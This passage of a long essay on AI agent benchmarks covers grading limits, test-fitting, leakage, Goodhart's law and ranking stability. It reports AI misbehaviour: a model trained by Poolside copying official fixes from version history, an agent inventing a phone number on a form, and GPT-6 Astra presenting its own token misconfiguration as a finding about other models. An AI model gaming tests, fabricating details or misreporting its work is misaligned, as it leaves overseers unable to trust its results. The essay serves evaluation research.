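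The mock office also doesn't change on its own while the agent works. In a real office, a guest may accept another invitation after the agent reads the calendar and before it books the meeting. A generator could add such changes, but each one adds acceptable outcomes that the grader has to recognise. The mock colleagues never object to a new time or misread an email. Even the simulated customer in τ-bench follows a script with one correct outcome.

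Some standards are hard to write down, and others fall outside what the grader checks. Zapier scores only the data an agent leaves behind, not its reply, so an agent that updates the records correctly and then gives its employer a false account of what it did would score as well as an honest one. Grading also usually happens as soon as the run ends, but a misfiled contract may do no harm until its renewal date eight months later.

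Most suites also mix task types in proportions that do not match any particular workplace. If pⱼ is the agent's pass rate on task type j, and wⱼ is that type's share of the actual work, then:

expected pass rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Suppose the agent passes 90% of meeting tasks and 40% of expense tasks. Its score on a suite with equal numbers of each is 65%. It would complete 80% of requests in an office where four in five concern meetings, but only 50% in an office where four in five concern expenses. The average score is wrong for both offices, but each could use the separate pass rates to estimate how the agent would do on its own mix of requests.

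Researchers disagree about where these weights should come from. Some map benchmarks to the labour market, as *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* did. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They say many ordinary tasks cannot justify the price of the best models, so a test of those models should concentrate on the fields where the models will matter most. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and cybersecurity.

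The disagreement is partly about which claim the score should support. A forecast of how much work AI will take over needs task weights from the whole labour market. A comparison of the most expensive models can reasonably leave out work that nobody would pay them to do. A shop choosing a help-desk agent needs neither set of weights, because its own record of customer requests is a better guide to the agent's work.

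A test set that matches the true frequencies can also miss rare, costly mistakes. If one request in 500 involves a large payment, a random sample of 200 requests has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. A generator can produce as many of these requests as the tester wants, so the tester can measure their error rate separately and weight it by the cost of a mistake.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

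In 2025, researchers argued publicly over how much a failure on controlled tasks can prove. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that the researchers could make larger without changing the rules. The tasks and grading were artificial, and the models had no tools, so these were not agent tests.

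One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, n actors and their n talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The third puzzle involved swapping rows of checkers, and the fourth involved rearranging stacks of blocks. A model had to list all its moves, and a simulator checked each one. The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

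Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because results on published mathematics problems were hard to interpret. Human contestants did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, possibly because the 2024 problems were in their training data.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote out less of their working, although they had room for more. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help, even though they then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, and suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable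 reasoning".

Critics objected that some of the answers were too long for the models to write. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the list alone would need about 330,000 tokens, and the main models had a limit of 64,000. Even the solution for 13 disks would not fit. In response, the revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But length does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks, where the solution has 127 or 255 moves and fits easily. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about move 40.

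A small, steady error rate could explain much of this collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of making L moves without a mistake is 0.99ᴸ. It would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. The model would choose each move equally well in the larger puzzles, but it would have more chances to make a mistake.

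Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the failures by running the model DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. Random sampling is therefore an unlikely cause, but a model can still make mistakes at a steady rate without it.

The River Crossing results support their argument better. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four. The same model almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, so length cannot explain the difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them in training. If so, size reliably measures difficulty only within one puzzle, and a model's failure on one puzzle is weak evidence of how it will perform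 on another.

The experiment's plainest error was also in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the experiment for including these unsolvable puzzles. A grader that accepts only a complete list of valid moves fails every model on them, even one that correctly says the task is impossible. The Apple team now reports only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and points out that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three. Its main finding on this puzzle still holds, but running a solver on every instance, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, would have caught the error before publication.

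*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) challenges the interpretation more directly. In a preliminary test, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The reply also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas finding the shortest way to rearrange blocks can require a long search.

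Shojaee and colleagues respond that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it. This defends a claim about carrying out a long procedure unaided, but it does not support a claim about agents, because they can usually write and run a program, and an employer who needed the disks moved would count that as a success.

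Models have since improved quickly at other games with fixed rules. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty within six months. Epoch AI now finds that the best models play the board game Earthborne Rangers better on average than the median human. These results do not show how the newer models would do on the four Apple puzzles, but they make the failures of a few 2025 models weaker evidence of a lasting barrier.

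### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has studied how much passing a test shows about an agent's usefulness in real work. METR (2025) noticed an apparent conflict in its own results. Its tests suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take a person about an hour, but in a trial with software developers, AI tools slowed the developers down, even though many of their tasks were about that long. One possible reason was that agents are better at work that a program can grade, while people often give them work that can't be graded that way.

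In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks are real, so the study's findings concern automatic grading, not generated tasks. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

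Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automatic grader's with this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it.

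The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so chance alone could move it by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error do not account for this. The two gaps imply that the agents' average test score was about 58% and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their attempts before the adjustment. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true acceptance rate for human patches were 55%, or grow to about 30 points if it were 81%, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

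The maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. They rejected others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had wrongly passed them. The mix of reasons varied between models, which a pass rate cannot show. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models.

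METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and told maintainers not to demand new tests, both of which helped the agents. But maintainers might have recognised old human patches, which would have favoured the humans. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests, although some of those tests are flawed. It checked patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

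The most important caveat is that the agents made one attempt and received no comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise after review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents are unable to write acceptable code, and thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. (It also estimated how the gap is changing over time, but that result depends on the choice of models.) The study measures how often a first draft is ready to use, which is more useful than the benchmark score for a team deciding how much time to set aside for review.

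### Tests on paid work

METR kept the benchmark's tasks and changed the grader, while Epoch AI changed both. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that building complex benchmarks is a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs, even when the tasks are as realistic as those in GDPval. It proposes trying AI on one's own job instead.

Epoch AI has tested AI models on a range of its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. People grade the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average.

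Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean that 65% of the work was ready. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. A grader that checked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion might have passed this work.

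Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

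An index can hide such differences because it averages abilities that matter more for some jobs than for others. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which covers the previous versions of the same two models, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. The same average should not be used to choose a model for both programming and mathematics.

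The 17-point gap is uncertain because the test has few tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. The choice of tasks also makes the models look weaker, because Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try and that staff now partly automate. The average describes work at only one small research organisation.

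The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, testing agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer models also had a better harness, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

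Scale AI found that 45.6% of the early failed submissions fell short of professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A program could catch many of the malformed ones, such as empty folders and videos that stop halfway, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a client would accept a finished animation.

None of these comparisons shows how well scores on generated tasks predict results on real ones. METR's study used only real tasks, and Epoch AI's index mixes many kinds of benchmark. A direct study would run the same models on both generated and real tasks, then check whether the rankings agree. It would need a good number of models, because with only six, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 (where 1 is perfect agreement) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

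A high correlation could still mislead if the study included both very weak and very strong models, because almost any two tests would rank them similarly. A buyer usually chooses among a few models near the top, so the study would also have to show that the generated tasks can separate models of similar strength.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend complementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, difficult real-world tasks, usually involving live services or users. Evaluators may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they study the transcript closely instead of relying on a score.

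They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, which can inflate scores. An agent may also fail because of a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can use a website, even though it could have done the rest of the work. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks has to keep the cost of each one low. But running a single job with a generous budget can reveal an ability before it becomes cheap and common, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

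In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times: four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent could not find login details it already had.

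The transcript showed behavior that a pass or fail score would have missed. When a form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. Partway through the wait for the review, it found a cheaper way to check on it and cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour, though no one had told it to save money. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so even a real institution's acceptance can be a lenient test.

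The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. At that price, 200 tasks would cost $200,000 per model. With so few runs, an open-world evaluation cannot rank models or measure reliability. One success in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Repeating the test may not help much, because Apple can change its process and later agents may find accounts of the experiment online.

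Judging the results takes expertise, and experts can disagree about them. When Anthropic's agents built a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer) for about $20,000, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics said it fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Human help makes judging harder, because someone has to decide which obstacles were incidental. Kapoor and colleagues attributed the software crash to the infrastructure rather than the agent, and they acknowledge that this was a judgement call. They recommend that evaluators state in advance what ability they are testing, record every intervention and publish the transcripts.

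The invented phone number shows how an open-world evaluation can lead to a useful generated test. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to make up the number. One run can't show whether they are right, but researchers could run the agent on 200 generated forms, each with one required detail missing, both with and without that instruction. The grader would only have to check whether the agent asked for the missing detail or filled in something false.

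## How developers come to fit a public test

Developers can run a public test as often as they like while they build an agent. They keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest, so the score tends to rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

Developers can fit an agent to a public test in four ways. They can build several variants and publish the one that scores highest, or adjust the prompts and harness until the score improves. More directly, they can train the model on similar tasks or, most directly, on the test tasks themselves. Only training on the test tasks breaks a rule that researchers agree on, and it can happen by accident because developers train models on web text, which includes many test tasks. The other three methods are normal engineering. Training on similar tasks may also make the agent better at the work, so a higher score can be partly real progress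 and partly fit to the test.

### Compilers tuned to Dhrystone

The computer industry faced this problem in the 1980s. In 1984, Reinhold Weicker wrote Dhrystone, an artificial program for comparing the speed of computers. He based its mix of operations on statistics from real programs, such as how often they called procedures. The score is how many times per second a computer completes the program's main loop. Dhrystone therefore has both a synthetic task and automatic grading.

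Dhrystone scores became important enough that compiler vendors tuned their products to raise them. The benchmark spends much of its time copying strings of text. Unlike most strings in real programs, these have a known, constant length and start at convenient points in memory, so a compiler can replace the usual copying loop with a short run of fixed instructions. This sometimes overstated a computer's speed by more than 30%.

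Compiler writers also used a technique that deletes calculations whose results a program never uses. It is a sensible way to speed up real programs, but a benchmark is full of such calculations because nobody needs its output. In 1988, Weicker and Rick Richardson, who had written the C version of Dhrystone, released a new version designed to defeat several of these techniques, but it was only partly successful.

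### Choosing the best of ten variants

A score can rise even if nobody tunes anything to the test. Suppose the company with the 200 office tasks builds ten variants of its agent, each with a slightly different prompt, and every variant would complete 60% of such tasks in the long run. On 200 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so some variants land above 60% by luck and others below. The company publishes the best one. If the N variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, then:

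expected excess of the best score = c(N) × standard error

Here c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. With ten variants, the excess is 1.54 × 3.5, or about 5.4 points, so the company would announce a genuine result of roughly 65% for an agent that completes 60% of tasks. With 100 variants, the excess would be 8.8 points.

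The variants' errors are correlated because all ten attempt the same 200 tasks. If those tasks are easier than average, all ten scores rise together, which does not help any variant beat the others. If the correlation is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the earlier example of predictable and unpredictable tasks, half of the variance came from the choice of tasks and half from luck during the runs. If the ten variants share the same strengths, ρ is 0.5 and the excess falls to about 3.8 points. Running every task ten times would reduce it to about 1.2 points.

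Repeated runs help less if the variants have different strengths. One may be good at the kinds of expense claim in the suite, while another is good at kinds the suite leaves out. The company will then tend to choose the variant that suits these 200 tasks. Repeating the test will keep favoring that variant, so the company would need new tasks to discover the mistake.

Some variants may also be better than others, in which case choosing by score helps somewhat. Suppose the variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and their errors are again independent. On average, the highest-scoring of ten variants will score about 6.2 points above the average variant, of which 1.5 points come from a higher true pass rate and 4.7 from luck.

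Publishing the best of several runs raises scores less on larger tests, but the gaps between competitors are also smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified, so publishing the best of ten runs would add about 2.3 points. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that neighbouring agents in that benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests.

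### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The platform calculates each model's rating from its wins and losses. Because users write the prompts and judge the answers, the case is evidence about selection but not about synthetic tasks or automatic graders.

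Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 243 models and 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies had tested many unpublished variants at once and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

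To measure the benefit, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true. The intervals are about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, and two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average. But the reply does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of several results is exploiting that noise.

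The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. With a standard error of 11, as in the Cohere experiment, the formula for equally good variants gives about 17 points for the best of 10 and 22 for the best of 27. The gain for any one company depends on how many votes each variant had received when the company chose among them.

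LMArena also says that users keep voting after a model's release, so lucky early votes count for less and less. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it promised to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. A fixed suite of agent tasks has nothing like these new votes, so a lucky score stays on the leaderboard.

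Meta also optimised a chatbot for the arena, which goes further than selection. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledged entering this version of Llama 4, and the ordinary version performed much worse when Meta submitted it.

### Tuning the prompt and the harness

A developer who reads the transcripts of failed runs can usually find a way to raise the score. In the office suite, an engineer might add a line to the prompt telling the agent to write times in the format that the grader accepts. Suppose the agent correctly completes 72 of the 120 tasks that require a time in an email, but fails 18 of those 72 because it uses the wrong format. The new line turns those failures into passes and adds 9 points to the score, although the agent is no better at arranging meetings. A line telling the agent to read every guest's calendar before it moves anything might add the same 9 points, and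 it would also help in a real office.

Developers have more room to tune the harness than the prompt. Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that SWE-agent, a coding harness, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model. Programmers who use the same harness may get some of that benefit. By contrast, the specially engineered ARC-AGI-3 harness described earlier greatly improved the score in one game but made no difference in another.

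Tuning distorts comparisons most when only one side has done it. A company announcing a new model may search for the settings that suit it best, then copy its competitors' scores from older announcements or public leaderboards. Marie traced copied scores through the announcements of four models released in the same week of September 2026. Quoting a published score is legitimate, but readers may mistake the resulting table for a controlled experiment.

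The announcements also gave very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On AutomationBench, the simulated-company test, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie suspects the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring. Both put Opus 5 ahead, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's.

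### Training on tasks of the same kind

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. They distinguish it from training on the test data and do not consider it malpractice. For instance, a developer may add question-and-answer examples to the training text, or try several mixes of training data and choose the one that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an unusually direct method, which trains a program to recognise documents that resemble benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top-ranked 10% of the training text.

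Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 models with two automatically graded tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), neither of which is an agent test. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The team then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap almost disappeared.

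Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had more training on similar questions. When the team gave the extra training to only some of the older models, a gap like the original one opened between them and the rest. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorisation would not easily explain that change, because the questions were the same in both formats.

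*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a similar pattern among mathematics models. Versions trained for reasoning scored on average 27 points higher than the model they started from. Wang and Heckel then trained every model further, first on one question with its answer and then on the test questions without answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. This removed most of the gap. However, models trained on the output of the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, which suggests that their earlier gains did not come only from familiarity with the task.

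The original training is still useful to a buyer whose work resembles the test, because the buyer uses the model as delivered and benefits from its familiarity with the format. But these results weaken the claim that a higher-scoring model has more general ability, since a little practice may raise a competitor's score to the same level.

The benefits of such training are clearer for coding agents. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) cites several studies in which models programmed better after training on tasks built like those in SWE-bench, with a problem to fix and software tests to grade the result. *daVinci-Env* (2026) offers 45,300 tasks of this kind from about 12,800 software projects, leaving out those in SWE-bench Verified. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including some from Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench,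 to find copies and close paraphrases. Such checks guard against training on the test itself, but an agent trained on the remaining tasks has still practised the test's format.

The distinction is harder to maintain when a program generates the tasks. If the office company trains its agent on 10,000 tasks made with new seeds, those tasks may include none of the 200 test instances. But the agent will still have practised all 20 templates, with the same tools, the same twelve employees and the same grader. Its score would be good evidence only of how well it handles those 20 kinds of request.

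Training on data from a public test can raise scores on similar tests while barely improving performance on other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena conversations in the training data. When the share went from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to the live arena, though it is still useful evidence about fixed tests.

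### Practice environments for sale

Developers now buy much of the material their models practise on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a simulated workplace, a supply of tasks and a grader, the same parts that make up a synthetic benchmark.

AI laboratories spend heavily on such environments. Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. A commentator's newsletter, *Don't build an RL environment startup*, says that leading laboratories regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of office software such as Salesforce. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab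 Training* gives an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, but that figure covers many kinds of data and does not list environments separately.

Some companies supply both training environments and benchmarks. iMerit's *Environments and Training Data for RL Gyms* advertises simulated workplaces with synthetic data for both purposes. Halluminate sells training environments for financial work and also publishes a benchmark of 88 problems about company acquisitions, based on anonymised data from real deals. Doing both makes sense because the same experts can write both sets of tasks. But a customer's model may then do well on the benchmark partly because it was trained on the same company's tools, task style and grading habits. The advertisements don't show whether this has raised any model's score.

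Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's trade in training data, alleges that some data companies create leaderboards and then sell model developers matching "sprint packs" of training material, including reworded questions, to raise the developers' scores. A developer that buys a pack may never see the original test, even though the seller wrote the pack to fit it.

### When the test or its answers leak in

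A model that has trained on test questions may also have real skill. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' results on GSM8K and on a new set of similar problems called GSM1k. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had trained on those questions. The leading models showed little or no drop, and even the model families with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems.

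Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves noted possible memorisation of SWE-bench coding problems when they announced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

An agent can also learn during training to find the answers, as the AI company Poolside discovered. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the model gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64% was enough for first place on the leaderboard. The benchmark uses real software problems, and the task files contained each project's version history. That history still included entries from after the problem was fixed, so the agent could search it for the official solution and copy it.

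Poolside had not set out to teach its model to look up answers, but training that rewards only the final result strengthens any habit that leads to a pass. The team became suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks, and it removed the later history from the task files. A less careful company could have published the 64% score in good faith. Comparing results across benchmarks might not always reveal the problem, because Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench, another coding test.

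### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, summarised in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). All four occur in benchmarks and call for different remedies.

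Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure is never perfectly correlated with the goal. Anyone who selects for a high score selects partly for ability and partly for whatever else affects the score. For example, the office agent scored 6.2 points above the average of ten variants but was only 1.5 points better. A tester who knows the number of variants and how noisy the scores are can predict this error and correct for it.

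In the extremal form, the relationship between score and ability holds over the usual range but changes at the extremes. Ganhotra reports that the best score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Early in that rise, a higher score probably meant that an agent could solve more problems. Above about 70%, however, an agent has to pass some of the tasks OpenAI judged broken, so an extra point at 75% doesn't mean the same thing as an extra point at 30%.

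Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with ability but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. In benchmarks, familiarity with the question format can be such a feature. Models that know more may also handle the multiple-choice format better, but practising the format raises an MMLU score without adding knowledge.

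The adversarial form requires a person or system that works against the measure. A vendor that writes training material to match its own leaderboard would be one example, and an agent that searches a project's history for the official fix is another. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described this form as unlikely to appear in its experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies. Coding agents now use them, and closing one loophole may lead an agent to look for the next.

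El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely if very large gaps are not too rare. The do-nothing agent outscored GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks, so a developer who cared only about the score would have done this kind of harm by replacing a somewhat useful agent with a useless one.

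### Why rankings often survive on new tests

If years of fitting had made a public test meaningless, models that did well on it should lose their lead on new tasks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image recognition tests that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Both tests use real photographs and automatic grading. The team built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as possible.

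Accuracy fell by 3–15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14 points on the new ImageNet images, but the models' ranking barely changed. The newer models lost the least, even though their designers had the most chance to fit the old test. Each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that fitting the old test was an unlikely cause of the drop. A buyer who had picked the highest-scoring model would still have chosen well, but would have expected it to be more accurate than it was on new images.

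This stability is less certain for language models. The image models had mostly learned from the same training images, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own data and rarely discloses it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the models to two students, the weaker of whom has crammed for the exam. The ranking survives if everyone crams equally, but it may not if only some do.

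Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this explanation on 61 models and 24 question-answering benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. The average between pairs of benchmarks was 0.51, which means that two benchmarks ranked about three in four pairs of models in the same order. After every model had trained on practice questions for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.74, or about seven in eight pairs. Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement. The models were all small by current standards, with fewer than 14 billion parameters.

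Agent rankings can hold up well on new tasks from the same source. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public and on held-out tasks and found a τ of 0.87, which means that about 20 of the 300 possible pairs changed places. Scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. This is good evidence that the entries had not merely memorised the public tasks. It is weaker evidence against training on similar tasks, because that would raise scores on both sets. (Held-out tasks also lose their value if developers get too much feedback from them, as a later section explains.)

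Changing the harness seems to affect scores more than rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a small set of tasks to predict agents' results on whole benchmarks. With unfamiliar harnesses, the predicted scores became unreliable, but the predicted order stayed close to the true one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agent benchmarks differ sharply in how clearly they separate models, so rankings from some benchmarks are more trustworthy than others.

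Rankings carry over less well to a different kind of test. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual skills that agents need. On its spatial-planning tasks, 12 models ranked in nearly the same order as on an interactive test of similar skills, with a rank correlation of 0.895. For the whole benchmark, the correlation was 0.67 with a test of general visual reasoning, 0.59 with a test of science questions and 0.44 with a test of chart reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second on AgentVQA but fifth on the science questions.

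## How to tell whether a model was trained on the test

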